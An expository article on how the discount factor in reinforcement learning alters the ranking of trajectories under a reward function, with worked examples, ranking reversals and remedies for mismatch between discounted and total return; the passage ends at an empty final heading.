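# How the discount factor affects whether a reward function agrees with human preferences over trajectories

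## What does it mean for a reward and a discount to agree with a person's preferences?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns how to behave by trying actions and receiving numerical scores for the results. At each discrete time step, the agent observes the state of its environment (such as a robot's position or the arrangement of pieces on a board), takes an action and arrives in a new state. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. A trajectory, written τ, is the resulting sequence of states and actions from a starting state, and it can be finite or infinite.

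A reward function, r, gives a number to each step of a trajectory. To compare two trajectories one has to add those numbers up, and the usual way of adding them gives later rewards less weight. The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. The weighted sum is the return:

G(τ) = Σ γ^t r(t+1) = r(1) + γ r(2) + γ² r(3) + …

Here t starts at 0, so the first reward keeps its full weight. Suppose a delivery robot travels for two steps, with a reward of −1 each, and receives 10 on the third step for handing over a parcel. With γ = 1 the return is −1 − 1 + 10 = 8. With γ = 0.9 the weights are 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and the return is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. With γ = 0.5 the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the return is −1 − 0.5 + 2.5 = 1. A trajectory that receives 3 on the first step and then stops has a return of 3 whatever the discount,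 so it ranks below the delivery at γ = 1 and γ = 0.9 but above it at γ = 0.5.

### Rankings of trajectories and of lotteries

Whether a reward and a discount agree with a person's preferences depends only on how they order trajectories by return. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) defines the ranking that a pair (r, γ) induces, in which trajectory A ranks at least as high as trajectory B exactly when G(A) ≥ G(B). Doubling every reward doubles every return, so the ranking stays the same, but changing γ can change the ranking.

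Agents can rarely choose an exact trajectory, because the environment, and often the policy, involves chance. A policy produces a trajectory distribution, or lottery over trajectories. The reward function and discount factor together rank these lotteries by expected return, which is the average of the returns weighted by their probabilities.

A ranking of lotteries determines how much worse one outcome is than another, which a ranking of certain outcomes does not, as shown by a driving example that Muslimani and colleagues take from earlier work. A safe drive to the destination has a return of 10, staying parked has 0, and a crash has −50. Nearly everyone would rank the three in that order. A lottery with a 90% chance of the safe drive and a 10% chance of the crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, so it ranks above staying parked. But a person would probably rather leave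 the car parked than crash on one trip in ten. The reward and discount then agree with the person about every certain outcome but disagree about the gamble. With these returns, the gamble ranks above parking at any crash risk below one in six. To rank the 10% gamble below parking, the designer would have to give the crash a return below −90.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) defines goals on the same basis. A goal is a preference relation over distributions of histories (finite sequences of observations and actions), without reference to any particular environment. The environment only limits which distributions an agent can bring about, and policies are ranked by the distributions they produce. The paper also separates the case where the preferences are the agent's own from the case relevant to alignment, where they belong to a designer who wants something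 done.

A reward-discount pair is aligned with a person when it ranks trajectories and trajectory distributions as that person does. This definition assumes that the person has such a ranking, an assumption Knox states explicitly in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. The slides define a perfectly aligned reward function as one that matches the person's preferences over distributions of outcomes. Other definitions require less. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, require only that a reward function adhere to a given preference ordering over trajectories. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, consider a reward function human-aligned if, for every pair in a finite list of trajectory pairs the person has judged, the preferred trajectory has the strictly higher return.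 This condition is easy to check, but a reward function that meets it may still fail on a pair outside the list.

All three definitions treat alignment as a property of the reward function alone. But the returns in the last definition depend on γ, so a reward function can satisfy every comparison under one discount and fail some of them under another. Shi and Knox can leave out the discount because they score a trajectory by a weighted sum of features of the whole trip, such as its duration and cost. When rewards arrive step by step and are discounted, alignment is a property of the reward function and the discount together.

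The comparisons also need a common starting point. Suppose two robots on a grid each receive −1 for every move until they reach a goal, with γ = 1. The first starts three moves from the goal but wanders and takes six, for a return of −6. The second starts ten moves away and goes straight there, for a return of −10. The first has the higher return, but an observer judging how well each robot acted would prefer the second, whose return is lower only because it started further away. Muslimani and colleagues therefore compare only trajectories that share a start state, or lotteries that share a distribution of start states.

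There is also a technical reason to compare only trajectory distributions with the same start distribution. Designers often add terms to a reward function to speed up learning. One common kind, potential-based shaping, shifts the return of an endless trajectory by an amount that depends only on where it began. If two trajectory distributions have the same start distribution, the average shift is the same for both, so their order doesn't change. Muslimani and colleagues prove that if the start distributions differ, some shaping term can reverse the order.

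### Why the best policy is not enough

A weaker standard than agreement on the whole ranking requires only that the optimal policy be the one the person wants. A reward function can meet this standard and still order many pairs of trajectories wrongly. Knox's slides describe a car that earns +1 for each step of progress and −1 for a crash. A drive that makes four good steps and then crashes has a return of 3, and a car that never moves has a return of 0. A completed drive would earn more than either, so the optimal policy is the right one, but the reward function wrongly ranks the crash above the parked car.

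An agent that is still learning has not yet found the safe drive, so it follows lower-ranked policies and looks for changes that raise its expected return. For a parked car, driving off and crashing is such a change, and if the agent is learning on a real road, it will cause real crashes. Muslimani and colleagues make this objection to earlier methods that define alignment by optimal policies. In online learning, the agent's actions have real consequences while it learns, so its performance over its whole lifetime matters. The same problem arises when an agent never reaches the optimum because its network is too small or its training too short, since it will settle on the highest-ranked policy it can find.

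The weaker standard can be enough for a team that trains in a simulator and releases only the finished policy. Such a team can tolerate a reward that misranks trajectories below the best one, provided that training finds the best policy. But these misrankings are common. Knox reports that seven of nine published reward functions for autonomous driving gave a higher return to a drive that crashes halfway than to staying parked.

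### Why discount at all

Whether a task needs a discount depends first on whether it ends. Episodic tasks, such as a chess game or a trip to a destination, finish in a terminal state. Continuing tasks, such as regulating a chemical plant, go on without end. Some tasks can be treated either way. A designer can treat balancing a pole on a moving cart as episodic, with +1 for each step until the pole falls, or as continuing, with −1 for each fall and a discount that penalizes late falls less than early ones. A time limit doesn't by itself make a task episodic. Muslimani and colleagues treat one of their test problems, a small grid where an agent looks for food and water, as endless even though each run stops after 200 steps.

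In a continuing task, a reward of 1 at every step and a reward of 2 at every step both add up to infinity without discounting, so their sums can't rank the second above the first. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, the sum is finite. A reward of 1 at every step then adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The glossary in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the discount factor as both guaranteeing a finite sum and balancing immediate against long-term gain.

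Other methods also give a finite number. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, argue for ranking policies by their average reward per step, which needs no discount. A task that is sure to end also gives a finite total without one. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, come from robot motion planning, where tasks normally stop at a goal, and they regard the discount as an arbitrary parameter with little meaning in engineering. They also analyse conditions under which discounting makes an agent fail to reach its goal. Suppose, for example, that every step gives a reward of −1. Never arriving then gives a return of −∞ without a discount but only −10 at γ = 0.9, so an agent that must take an immediate reward of −12 to reach the goal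 gets a higher return by wandering forever. Knox shares some of this distaste, calling exponential discounting "a seemingly necessary evil" in continuing tasks and unnecessary in episodic ones.

Some designers discount rewards because they prefer results sooner. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) traces the idea to a 1937 economic model by Paul Samuelson, in which a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. Dewanto and Gallagher note that (1 − γ)/γ then works as an interest rate, so γ = 0.95 corresponds to about 5.3% per step. Discounting matters a good deal for a robot that receives 1 for escaping a maze and 0 otherwise. At γ = 1 every escape has a return of 1, however long it took, so the return doesn't favor faster escapes. At γ = 0.9 an escape on the tenth step has a return of about 0.39, and one on the twentieth about 0.14.

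The same weights also describe a process that has a 1 − γ chance of ending after each step because of something outside the agent's control, such as an engine failure or someone switching the robot off. The agent collects the first reward for certain, the second with probability γ, the third with probability γ², and so on. The expected undiscounted total therefore equals the expected discounted return, and the run lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. Dewanto and Gallagher add that this reading may be inaccurate where the chance of stopping depends on the state or the action. For example, a car's risk of crashing depends on how it drives, so a constant γ represents that risk poorly.

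The last common reason to discount is to help the agent learn. An agent estimates returns from experience, and each future reward in the sum adds random variation, so a long sum can be very noisy. *Processing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a discount to reduce this variance and explains the effect through the stopping process just described. The discount acts like a change in the environment that cuts each stretch of experience short, which leaves fewer random terms to add. In learning with neural networks, according to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a lower discount factor generally gives much more stable performance than γ = 1, even when the objective itself has no discounting. A discount chosen for these reasons is a setting of the algorithm, and it may not rank trajectories the way the designer intended.

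### What a given γ means in seconds

Values such as 0.9 and 0.99 look close together, and it is hard to tell by eye what either does to an event some way off. Knox suggests working out how long a reward takes to fall to a given fraction of its weight. The weight reaches 10% after log(0.1)/log(γ) steps, and multiplying by the length of a step turns that into time. Autonomous driving systems often use steps of 100 milliseconds, for which Knox gives these figures:

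| γ | Time to 10% of full weight | Time to 1% | Time to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.19 s | 4.37 s | 6.56 s |
| 0.99 | 22.9 s | 45.8 s | 68.7 s |
| 0.999 | 230 s | 460 s | 690 s |

Each row is about ten times the one above because dividing 1 − γ by ten makes the horizon roughly ten times longer. A reward matters gradually less as its delay grows, until it hardly matters, with no sharp cut-off.

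The length of a time step matters as much as γ. With γ = 0.99 and one step per day, a discounted reward falls to 10% of its original value after about 229 days. With 100-millisecond steps, this horizon is about 23 seconds. If an engineer halves the step to 50 milliseconds and keeps γ = 0.99, the horizon also halves, to about 11.5 seconds. To keep the original horizon, the engineer would have to raise γ to roughly 0.995, the square root of 0.99.

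For the car, a crash one minute ahead with a reward of −50 contributes about −27 to the return at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.99 it contributes about −0.12, which is a smaller loss than missing a single +1 reward for progress on the next step.

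## How can one reward function rank the same trajectories differently?

The delivery robot's trajectory ranked below a quick reward of 3 at γ = 0.5 and above it at γ = 0.9, so the two must draw level somewhere in between. To find the place, subtract one trajectory's rewards from the other's, step by step. Write d(t) for trajectory A's reward minus trajectory B's reward after t steps of delay, and fill out the shorter trajectory with zeros once it has ended. The gap between the two returns is then

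D(γ) = Σ γ^t d(t) = d(0) + d(1) γ + d(2) γ² + …

A ranks higher when D(γ) is positive, and B when it is negative. For trajectories of finite length, D is a polynomial in γ whose coefficients are the reward differences at each step. Polynomials are continuous, so the ranking can reverse only at a root, where D(γ) = 0. In the comparison of the delivery with the quick reward, the differences are −4, −1 and 10, so D(γ) = −4 − γ + 10γ², which equals zero at γ ≈ 0.684.

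Economists use the same polynomial to compare investments by present value, which is a return with money in place of rewards. *Ranking investment projects* (Foster and Mitra, 2003) gives conditions under which one project has a higher present value than another at every discount rate, and these conditions also apply to trajectories.

Descartes' rule of signs limits how many reversals there can be. The number of positive roots of D(γ) is either the number of sign changes in the differences d(t), ignoring zeros, or smaller than that by an even number. Roots above 1 don't matter because no discount factor exceeds 1. If the differences never change sign, one trajectory ranks higher at every γ above 0. If they change sign once, there is exactly one positive root, and it lies below 1 only when the undiscounted total D(1) has the opposite sign to the first nonzero difference. In the delivery example,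 the first difference is −4 and the total is 5, so there is one reversal.

### A single switch

In an example from Knox's slides, an agent in state s can go round either of two loops, each of which returns it to s after two steps. The left loop gives a reward of 1 on its first step and 0 on its second, while the right loop gives 0 and then 2. Going round the left loop forever has a return of 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²), and the right loop has a return of 2γ/(1 − γ²). The difference is (1 − 2γ)/(1 − γ²), which is zero only at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.4 the left loop has the higher return, 1.19 to 0.95, and at γ = 0.9 the right loop does, 9.47 to 5.26. The ranking switches only once even though the per-step reward differences (left minus right) are 1, −2, 1, −2 and so on, changing sign infinitely often, so the number of sign changes gives only an upper bound on the number of switches.

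Knox also argues indirectly that γ must matter. If γ never changed which policies were optimal, designers could set γ = 0, and nobody would have to work out which earlier action deserved credit for a later reward.

In the same way, discounting can shrink a late harm until it no longer determines the ranking. Suppose a car earns +1 on each of 50 steps and then crashes for −100, while a parked car earns 0. The driving car's return is (1 − γ^50)/(1 − γ) − 100γ^50. Without discounting, that is 50 − 100 = −50. At γ = 0.99, the progress contributes 39.5 and the crash subtracts 60.5, for a return of −21. At γ = 0.95, the progress contributes 18.5 and the crash subtracts only 7.7, so crashing ranks above staying parked. The ranking switches only once, at γ ≈ 0.976. If each step lasts 100 milliseconds, the crash is only five seconds away. A designer who checked the reward function by adding up the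 undiscounted rewards would miss the problem, because that sum ranks the parked car higher.

Discounting can also make a larger, later reward rank below a smaller, earlier one. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) compares a reward of 100 at time step 3 with a reward of 110 one step later. Their discounted values are 42.2 and 34.8 at γ = 0.75, and 85.7 and 89.6 at γ = 0.95. The difference is γ³(100 − 110γ), so the ranking switches at γ = 10/11, or about 0.909. Because γ³ doesn't affect the sign, the ranking under a fixed discount factor is the same whether the rewards are three steps away or three hundred.

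Discounting can also make many small rewards outweigh one large final reward. Suppose one trajectory earns 1 on each of 20 steps, and another earns nothing until it receives 30 on the twentieth. Without discounting, the second trajectory ranks higher, 30 to 20. It still ranks higher at γ = 0.99, by 24.8 to 18.2, but at γ = 0.95 it ranks lower, by 11.3 to 12.8. The ranking switches at about γ = 0.961. Adding small progress rewards to a task with a single reward at the end risks this reversal.

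The switch point doesn't always depend on the size of the rewards. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes two trajectories that start in the same state, s1. One visits s2 once and then stays in s3 forever, and the other visits s3 once and then stays in s2 forever. At γ = 1/2, the single visit has a weight of 1/2 and the endless stay has a weight of 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1/2, so the trajectories tie whatever the rewards are. Below 1/2, the trajectory that visits the higher-reward state first ranks higher, and above 1/2, the one that ends in that state does.

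### Rankings that switch back

A ranking that has reversed once may reverse again as γ rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A earns 0.72 at once, nothing on the second step and 1 on the third, while B earns only 1.7 on the second step. The differences are 0.72, −1.7 and 1, so

D(γ) = 0.72 − 1.7γ + γ² = (γ − 0.8)(γ − 0.9)

When γ is below 0.8, both factors are negative, so their product is positive and A ranks higher. B ranks higher between 0.8 and 0.9, and A ranks higher again above 0.9. A's immediate reward puts it ahead when γ is low, and its slightly larger total (1.72 against 1.70) puts it ahead when γ is near 1. A designer who found A ahead at both γ = 0.7 and γ = 0.95 would be wrong to assume that A is also ahead at 0.85.

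Economists call this reswitching. *A Financial Analysis of Reswitching* recounts Paul Samuelson's well-known 1966 example of two techniques for making champagne. The first uses 7 units of labor two periods before the sale. The second uses 2 units three periods before the sale and 6 units one period before. The producer pays interest on labor until the sale, so earlier labor costs more. The first technique is cheaper when the interest rate is above 100%, more expensive between 50% and 100%, and cheaper again below 50%. The switch points of 100% and 50% correspond to discount factors of 1/2 and 2/3. According to Mises Daily, the second technique costs more at very high rates because of the interest on its 2 earliest units, and at very low rates because it uses 8 units of labor in total rather than 7.

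Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, give a version for reinforcement learning. An agent can take a reward of 1 now or follow a path with rewards 0, 6 and −8. The path's return is 6γ − 8γ², which exceeds 1 only between γ = 1/4 and γ = 1/2. Another path has rewards 0, 8/3 and −16/9. Its return peaks at exactly 1 when γ = 3/4, so a root can also mark a tie without a reversal in ranking. They also prove that two policies can switch rank at any even number of discount factors, located anywhere between 0 and 1. To do this, they construct a polynomial that crosses zero at the chosen discount factors and use its coefficients as the rewards.

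In an environment with finitely many states and actions, the number of switches is finite. If a policy always takes the same action in a given state, its return is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two such returns is too, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many values of γ, called roots. Gan and colleagues use this fact to prove that the set of optimal policies changes at only finitely many discounts. For the same reason, the score that Muslimani and colleagues use to measure agreement with a person's rankings can change only at roots as γ varies. The ordering of these policies from each starting state stays the same for every γ between the largest root below 1 for any pair of them and 1.

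That last root can be very close to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) studies the discount factor beyond which the optimal policies no longer change. It uses "comparison polynomials", whose sign shows which of two policies is better at a given interest rate, and proves that bounding this threshold requires comparing only policies that differ in a single state. Earlier work cited in the paper constructs environments with n states in which 1/(1 − γ) at the threshold is of the order of 2^(n/3). Three extra states can double the horizon a designer needs, so no single discount factor, such as 0.999, is safe for every task.

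Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that raising γ can fail to restore the undiscounted ranking when an agent can go in circles. In their example, one step of a loop has a reward of −1 and the step back has a reward of γ, so each lap loses 1 − γ. The total (undiscounted) return is −∞ for looping forever and −2 for leaving. But the discounted return is −1 for looping and −1 − γ for leaving, so looping ranks higher at every γ between 0 and 1. This result depends on the reward changing with γ. If the reward for the step back is fixed at 0.99, looping still ranks higher at γ = 0.99, but raising γ above about 0.997 restores the undiscounted ranking. Many practitioners would choose a lower γ than that. Yin and colleagues also plot trajectories collected from training environments at γ = 0.97, and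 find that trajectories with the same discounted return vary widely in total return.

### When the discount cannot matter

Some pairs of trajectories keep the same order at every discount factor. Comparing running totals of undiscounted reward identifies many of these pairs. If trajectory A's total is at least as high as trajectory B's after every step, A ranks at least as high as B for every γ from 0 to 1.

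To prove this, let C(k) = d(0) + d(1) + … + d(k) be A's lead after k + 1 rewards. Each difference is the change in the lead, so d(k) = C(k) − C(k − 1). Put this into D(γ) and collect the terms that contain each lead. If the last difference is d(n), the result is

D(γ) = (1 − γ)[C(0) + γ C(1) + … + γ^(n−1) C(n−1)] + γ^n C(n)

This rearrangement is called summation by parts. When γ is between 0 and 1, all the weights on the leads are nonnegative, so if all the leads are nonnegative, D(γ) is too. The argument also works for infinite trajectories with bounded rewards and γ below 1, because the final term shrinks to zero.

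Foster and Mitra apply the check to two projects that are hard to rank by eye. The first yields −2, 2, 3, 4, 3 and the second yields −6, 3, 4, 6, 2. The differences, 4, −1, −1, −2, 1, change sign twice, so the ranking could reverse up to twice as the discount factor changes. But the running total of the differences is 4, 3, 2, 0, 1, which never falls below zero, so the first project is better at every discount factor.

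The same check shows whether the reward or the discount is at fault. In Knox's slides, a car makes four good steps and then crashes for −1, so its running lead over the parked car is 1, 2, 3, 4, 3. The lead is never negative, so no γ ranks the crash below parking, and the designer has to change the reward. In the 50-step example, the lead climbs to 50 and then drops to −50, so the ranking depends on γ.

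A pair can fail the check and still never reverse. Foster and Mitra's example is the differences 2, −5, 5, whose running lead is 2, −3, 2. The polynomial 2 − 5γ + 5γ² has no real roots and never falls below 0.75. To catch such cases they use a method from the mathematician Sergei Bernstein, which rewrites the polynomial in powers of γ and 1 − γ:

2 − 5γ + 5γ² = 2(1 − γ)² − γ(1 − γ) + 2γ²

If all the new coefficients were positive, the expression would be positive for every γ between 0 and 1. Here they are 2, −1, 2, so the test is not yet conclusive. Multiplying by (1 − γ) + γ, which equals 1, leaves the value unchanged but replaces the coefficients with sums of neighbors: 2, 1, 1, 2. These are all positive, so A is ahead at every γ between 0 and 1. Foster and Mitra prove that whenever A is ahead at every γ strictly between 0 and 1, repeating this step eventually leaves no negative coefficients.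 The differences 1, −6, 10, 1 need at least fifteen rounds because their polynomial comes very close to zero.

The running total matters more if the discount can vary from one step to the next. If A's lead C(k) is negative after some step k, then discount factors close to 1 up to that step and close to 0 afterwards bring the weighted sum close to C(k), which puts B ahead. Foster and Mitra prove that A is ahead under every such sequence of discounts only if it passes the running-total check. The check is therefore useful when nobody knows how the person weighs time, provided that their weights never rise with delay.

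A designer often knows a plausible range for γ. Foster and Mitra compare two projects whose payoffs differ by −4 in one period and 5 in the next, so their ranking switches at γ = 0.8. If everyone agrees that the interest rate is between 1% and 25%, the discount factor is between about 0.80 and 0.99, and the ranking is no longer in dispute.

### Trajectories of different length

Discounting also affects comparisons between trajectories that reach the same outcome at different speeds. *ProCredit* (2026), which studies language models trained on multi-turn tasks, analyzes the effect of inserting one turn that changes nothing. Every later reward then arrives one turn later and is multiplied by γ once more. This delay lowers the discounted return when a success lies ahead, as it did for the slower escapes from the maze, but raises it when a penalty lies ahead. At γ = 0.95, one idle turn before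 a penalty of −100 reduces its contribution to −95, so delaying a harm raises the return even if the delay does nothing to prevent it.

Trajectory length also determines whether adding a constant to every reward can change the ranking. Adding c at each of L steps raises the return by c(1 + γ + … + γ^(L−1)), which is cL at γ = 1. If all the trajectories have the same length, they gain the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. Endless trajectories with γ < 1 also keep their ranking, since each gains c/(1 − γ). Knox notes that such shifts leave the optimal policies unchanged if all possible trajectories from each state have equal length. Typical episodic tasks, which end at a goal or a failure, don't meet this condition.

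Suppose a robot receives −1 per step until it leaves a maze. With γ = 1, a 10-step escape has a return of −10 and a 20-step escape has a return of −20. Adding 2 to each step's reward changes the returns to 10 and 20, so the slower escape now ranks higher. Rewards after the episode ends stay at zero, so the change adds 2 to the return for every step the robot spends in the maze.

Two of Knox's reward functions for a grid with a goal differ by such a constant. One gives 0 for a move toward the goal and −1 for any other move. Going straight to the goal has a return of 0, the highest possible, at every discount factor. The other gives 1 for a move toward the goal and 0 for any other move. Under this function, a robot two moves from the goal gets a return of 1 + γ if it goes straight there. If it steps toward the goal and back again forever, its return is 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²). Stepping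 back and forth ranks higher when γ + γ² exceeds 1, which means γ above about 0.618. In this case a higher discount factor makes the ranking worse. Human trainers who give mostly positive rewards can create the same kind of loop by accident.

A fixed value V for reaching the end behaves differently from a constant added on every step. Without discounting, it adds V to the return of every trajectory that finishes, so it can't change their order. With discounting, it adds γ^L V to a trajectory of length L, and this amount shrinks as L grows. Yin and colleagues point out that changing V can therefore reverse the order of two trajectories' discounted returns without changing the order of their undiscounted returns.

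## Is the discount part of the goal or a setting of the learning algorithm?

Researchers use the symbol γ for two different numbers, which Knox calls the problem-side discount and the algorithmic discount. The problem-side discount is part of the goal and defines the return by which people judge a finished policy. The algorithmic discount is a setting of the learning algorithm, like the size of its update steps, and engineers choose it to keep training stable. In Knox's account, the algorithmic discount is never larger than the problem-side discount. Knox has seen no algorithmic discount above 0.999 in papers on deep reinforcement learning (which uses neural networks), and most papers use 0.99 or less.

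Dewanto and Gallagher similarly distinguish inherent discounting, which represents something in the world, such as an interest rate, from artificial discounting, which is only part of the solution method.

Confusing the two can change the goal without anyone noticing. Suppose the designer of the earlier car, which earns +1 on each of 50 steps and then crashes for −100, cares about the undiscounted total but trains at γ = 0.95 for stability. Crashing ranks above staying parked at that discount, so training may produce a car that crashes. The fault is obvious if the designer evaluates the car by its undiscounted return, which is −50 against 0 for parking. But if the designer also evaluates it at γ = 0.95, the crashing car gets about 10.8 and looks like a success.

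Most researchers evaluate by undiscounted return, according to Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*. The discount in their goal is therefore 1, whether or not they state it. The algorithms studied in the paper train one network to act (the actor) and another to predict returns (the critic), and the two can have different discounts. If the goal itself is discounted, the actor's update at step t should in theory be multiplied by γ^t. Programmers usually leave this weight out, and what the resulting update optimizes is an open problem. Zhang and colleagues built test tasks in which the reward changes sign after a certain step, and the weighted version performed better on them.

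### Stating episodic goals without a discount

Knox advises designers to leave every episodic task undiscounted, whatever discount the algorithm uses, because people do not appear to judge outcomes by exponential discounting and because an undiscounted return is easier to interpret. With a reward of −1 per step, an undiscounted return of −100 means the agent took 100 steps. At γ = 0.99, the same run has a return of −63.4, and a run twice as long has a return of −86.6.

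Games give a clearer case. If a win is worth 1 and every other outcome 0, the expected undiscounted return is the probability of winning. Suppose one policy wins 90% of its games, always on the 80th move, and another wins 65%, always on the 40th. At γ = 0.99 their expected discounted returns are 0.41 and 0.44, so the second policy ranks higher, which is the wrong order for a designer who only wants to win.

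Many tasks are better done sooner, but they don't necessarily need a discount. An undiscounted reward of −1 per step favors speed by ranking policies by their average time to the goal. A discounted reward for arriving also favors speed, but it can rank policies differently. Suppose one route out of a maze always takes 20 steps, while another takes 5 or 45 with equal probability, for an average of 25. With a reward of 1 for escaping and γ = 0.9, the expected return is 0.14 for the reliable route and 0.33 for the gamble. The gamble ranks higher because escaping in 5 steps instead of 20 adds 0.52 to the return, while escaping in 45 instead of 20 subtracts only 0.13. With −1 per step and no discount, the reliable route ranks higher, with an expected return of −20 against −25. Neither rule fits a parcel that becomes worthless at noon, but the designer can put the deadline into the reward as long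 as the state includes the time.

Knox's advice is harder to apply to money. If a program manages payments over ten years and the owner can earn interest in the meantime, an early payment is worth more by a constant proportion per year, so the discount is part of the goal even though the task ends. A constant risk of an outside shutdown is less of an exception, because the designer can include the shutdown as an event in the environment and leave γ at 1. Knox's advice therefore works best as a default for episodic tasks, and a designer should depart from it when the discount measures something real, such as interest.

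### Why engineers train with a lower discount

Many algorithms estimate the value of a state (the expected return from there on) as the next reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. Any error in the next state's estimate is therefore multiplied by γ when it enters the current state's estimate. If the algorithm uses the environment's exact transition probabilities and updates every state in each round, the largest error after a round is at most γ times the largest error before it. Reducing the largest error to 1% of its initial size then takes at most 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and at most 459 at γ = 0.99, but there is no such guarantee at γ = 1.

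Zhang and colleagues trained PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, on six simulated robots, with episodes of at most 1,000 steps and undiscounted return as the goal. They tried critic discounts of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1, and averaged 30 training runs for each. The best discount was always below 1, even though a discount of 1 matched the goal. This is partly because long sums of rewards have high variance. To see whether anything else was involved, the researchers gave the critic extra samples of the next state to average over, which ought to reduce variance. The extra samples did almost no harm at a discount of 0.99, but at 1 they made performance significantly worse in four of the six tasks, which suggests that the critic's predictions for unfamiliar states were poorer. The researchers conclude that a long horizon also makes it harder for the network to learn useful internal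 features.

A lower discount factor can also protect an agent from errors in its model of the environment. Some agents estimate from data how likely each action is to lead to each state, then compute the best policy for the estimated model. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) proves that such a policy can do better in the real environment when it is computed with a discount factor lower than the true one.

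One explanation for planner overfitting depends on how many policies could be optimal. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the best action in each state doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. As γ rises, more policies are optimal for some set of transition probabilities, and the planner is more likely to pick one that looks good only because of sampling errors. Fitting a curve with many parameters to a few points causes the same problem. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) finds that the number of candidate policies seems to grow gradually with γ, so small changes in the discount give useful control over overfitting.

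The best planning discount therefore depends on how much the agent has learned. *POMRL* (2022) finds that it rises as the agent collects more samples and as the agent gives more weight to correct prior knowledge of the environment. An engineer can use this result to raise the algorithmic discount during training while keeping the problem-side discount fixed.

With an exact model there are no sampling errors to guard against, so a shorter horizon cannot improve the plan. If rewards lie between 0 and R, raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 adds between 0 and 100R − 20R = 80R to any policy's return. The policy that is best at 0.95 can therefore fall short of the best return at 0.99 by at most 80R. This is a weak guarantee, since no policy can have a return above 100R. Jiang, Singh and Tewari look for features of the rewards and transitions that limit the loss more tightly in *On Structural Properties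 of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*. Dewanto and Gallagher note that the loss doesn't always fall as γ rises, because the same policy can be optimal in several separate ranges of γ.

### Maximizing the total through a discounted return

If the goal is to maximize total return but the algorithm maximizes discounted return, even a perfectly trained policy can fall short of the highest possible total return. Yin and colleagues prove a bound on how much total return the trained policy can lose. Two of the bound's three terms shrink to zero as the value estimates become accurate. The third is proportional to L(1 − γ), where L is the length of the longest possible trajectory, and further training doesn't reduce it. If L is 1,000 steps, L(1 − γ) is 10 at γ = 0.99 and 1 at γ = 0.999.

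If the agent can return to earlier states, it can loop forever, so L and the third term are infinite at every γ below 1. Raising γ then gives no guarantee, but an infinite bound doesn't prove that any loss occurs. In the looping example from Yin and colleagues, described earlier, no value of γ works only because one of the rewards changes with γ. With fixed rewards, the γ needed may in practice be so high that training becomes slow and unstable.

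Yin and colleagues offer two remedies that leave γ unchanged. One changes the value the algorithm assigns to the terminal state, which is normally zero. In their loop, a terminal value of 2/γ raises the return for leaving from −1 − γ to −1 + γ, above the −1 for looping.

If every step has the same reward, the right range of terminal values is easy to find. With −1 per step, γ = 0.99 and a terminal value V, a trajectory of L steps has a return of

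G = −100 + 0.99^L (V + 100)

When V is above −100, the last term is positive and shrinks with length, so shorter trajectories rank higher, which matches their order by total return. When V is below −100, the order reverses. Yin and colleagues confirmed this by training agents to swing up a two-part arm, with a reward of −1 per step and a limit of 500 steps. At V = 0 the agents succeeded in fewer than 100 steps, and at V = −100.1 they never raised the arm. For balancing a pole with a reward of +1 per step, the boundary is +100. One algorithm balanced the pole for the full 500 steps at V = 0 and dropped it within ten at V = 100.1.

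Unequal rewards make the terminal value harder to set, because the safe range depends on the transition probabilities. The other remedy therefore recalibrates the rewards in recorded trajectories. The algorithm sorts the trajectories by total return, sorts their discounted returns separately, and matches the two lists in order, so that the trajectory with the lowest total is assigned the lowest discounted return. Among the better trajectories, it also enforces a minimum gap, so that a clearly higher total gets a clearly higher discounted return. Finally, it adds a constant to each trajectory's rewards so that its discounted return equals the assigned one.

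Of the two 20-step trajectories from earlier, the first has a reward of 1 on every step and the second has a single reward of 30 at the end. The second has the higher total, 30 against 20, but at γ = 0.95 it has the lower discounted return, 11.3 against 12.8. The algorithm swaps the two returns by adding about 0.12 to the reward at every step of the second trajectory and subtracting the same amount at every step of the first.

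Yin and colleagues applied the method halfway through training in four simulated control tasks. At γ = 0.97 it improved performance in all of them, and in two versions of a lunar landing task it made results comparable to those at γ = 0.99. They also tested it on two walking robots with episodes of up to 8,000 steps. Recalibrated training at γ = 0.99 mostly beat ordinary training at γ = 0.999, where returns often exceeded 1,000 and the network fitted them badly. Each result averages only five runs. The method can also give the same action in the same state different rewards in different trajectories, so the altered rewards help the algorithm learn but no longer form a reward function that a designer could read as a statement of the goal.

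### Continuing tasks and the average reward

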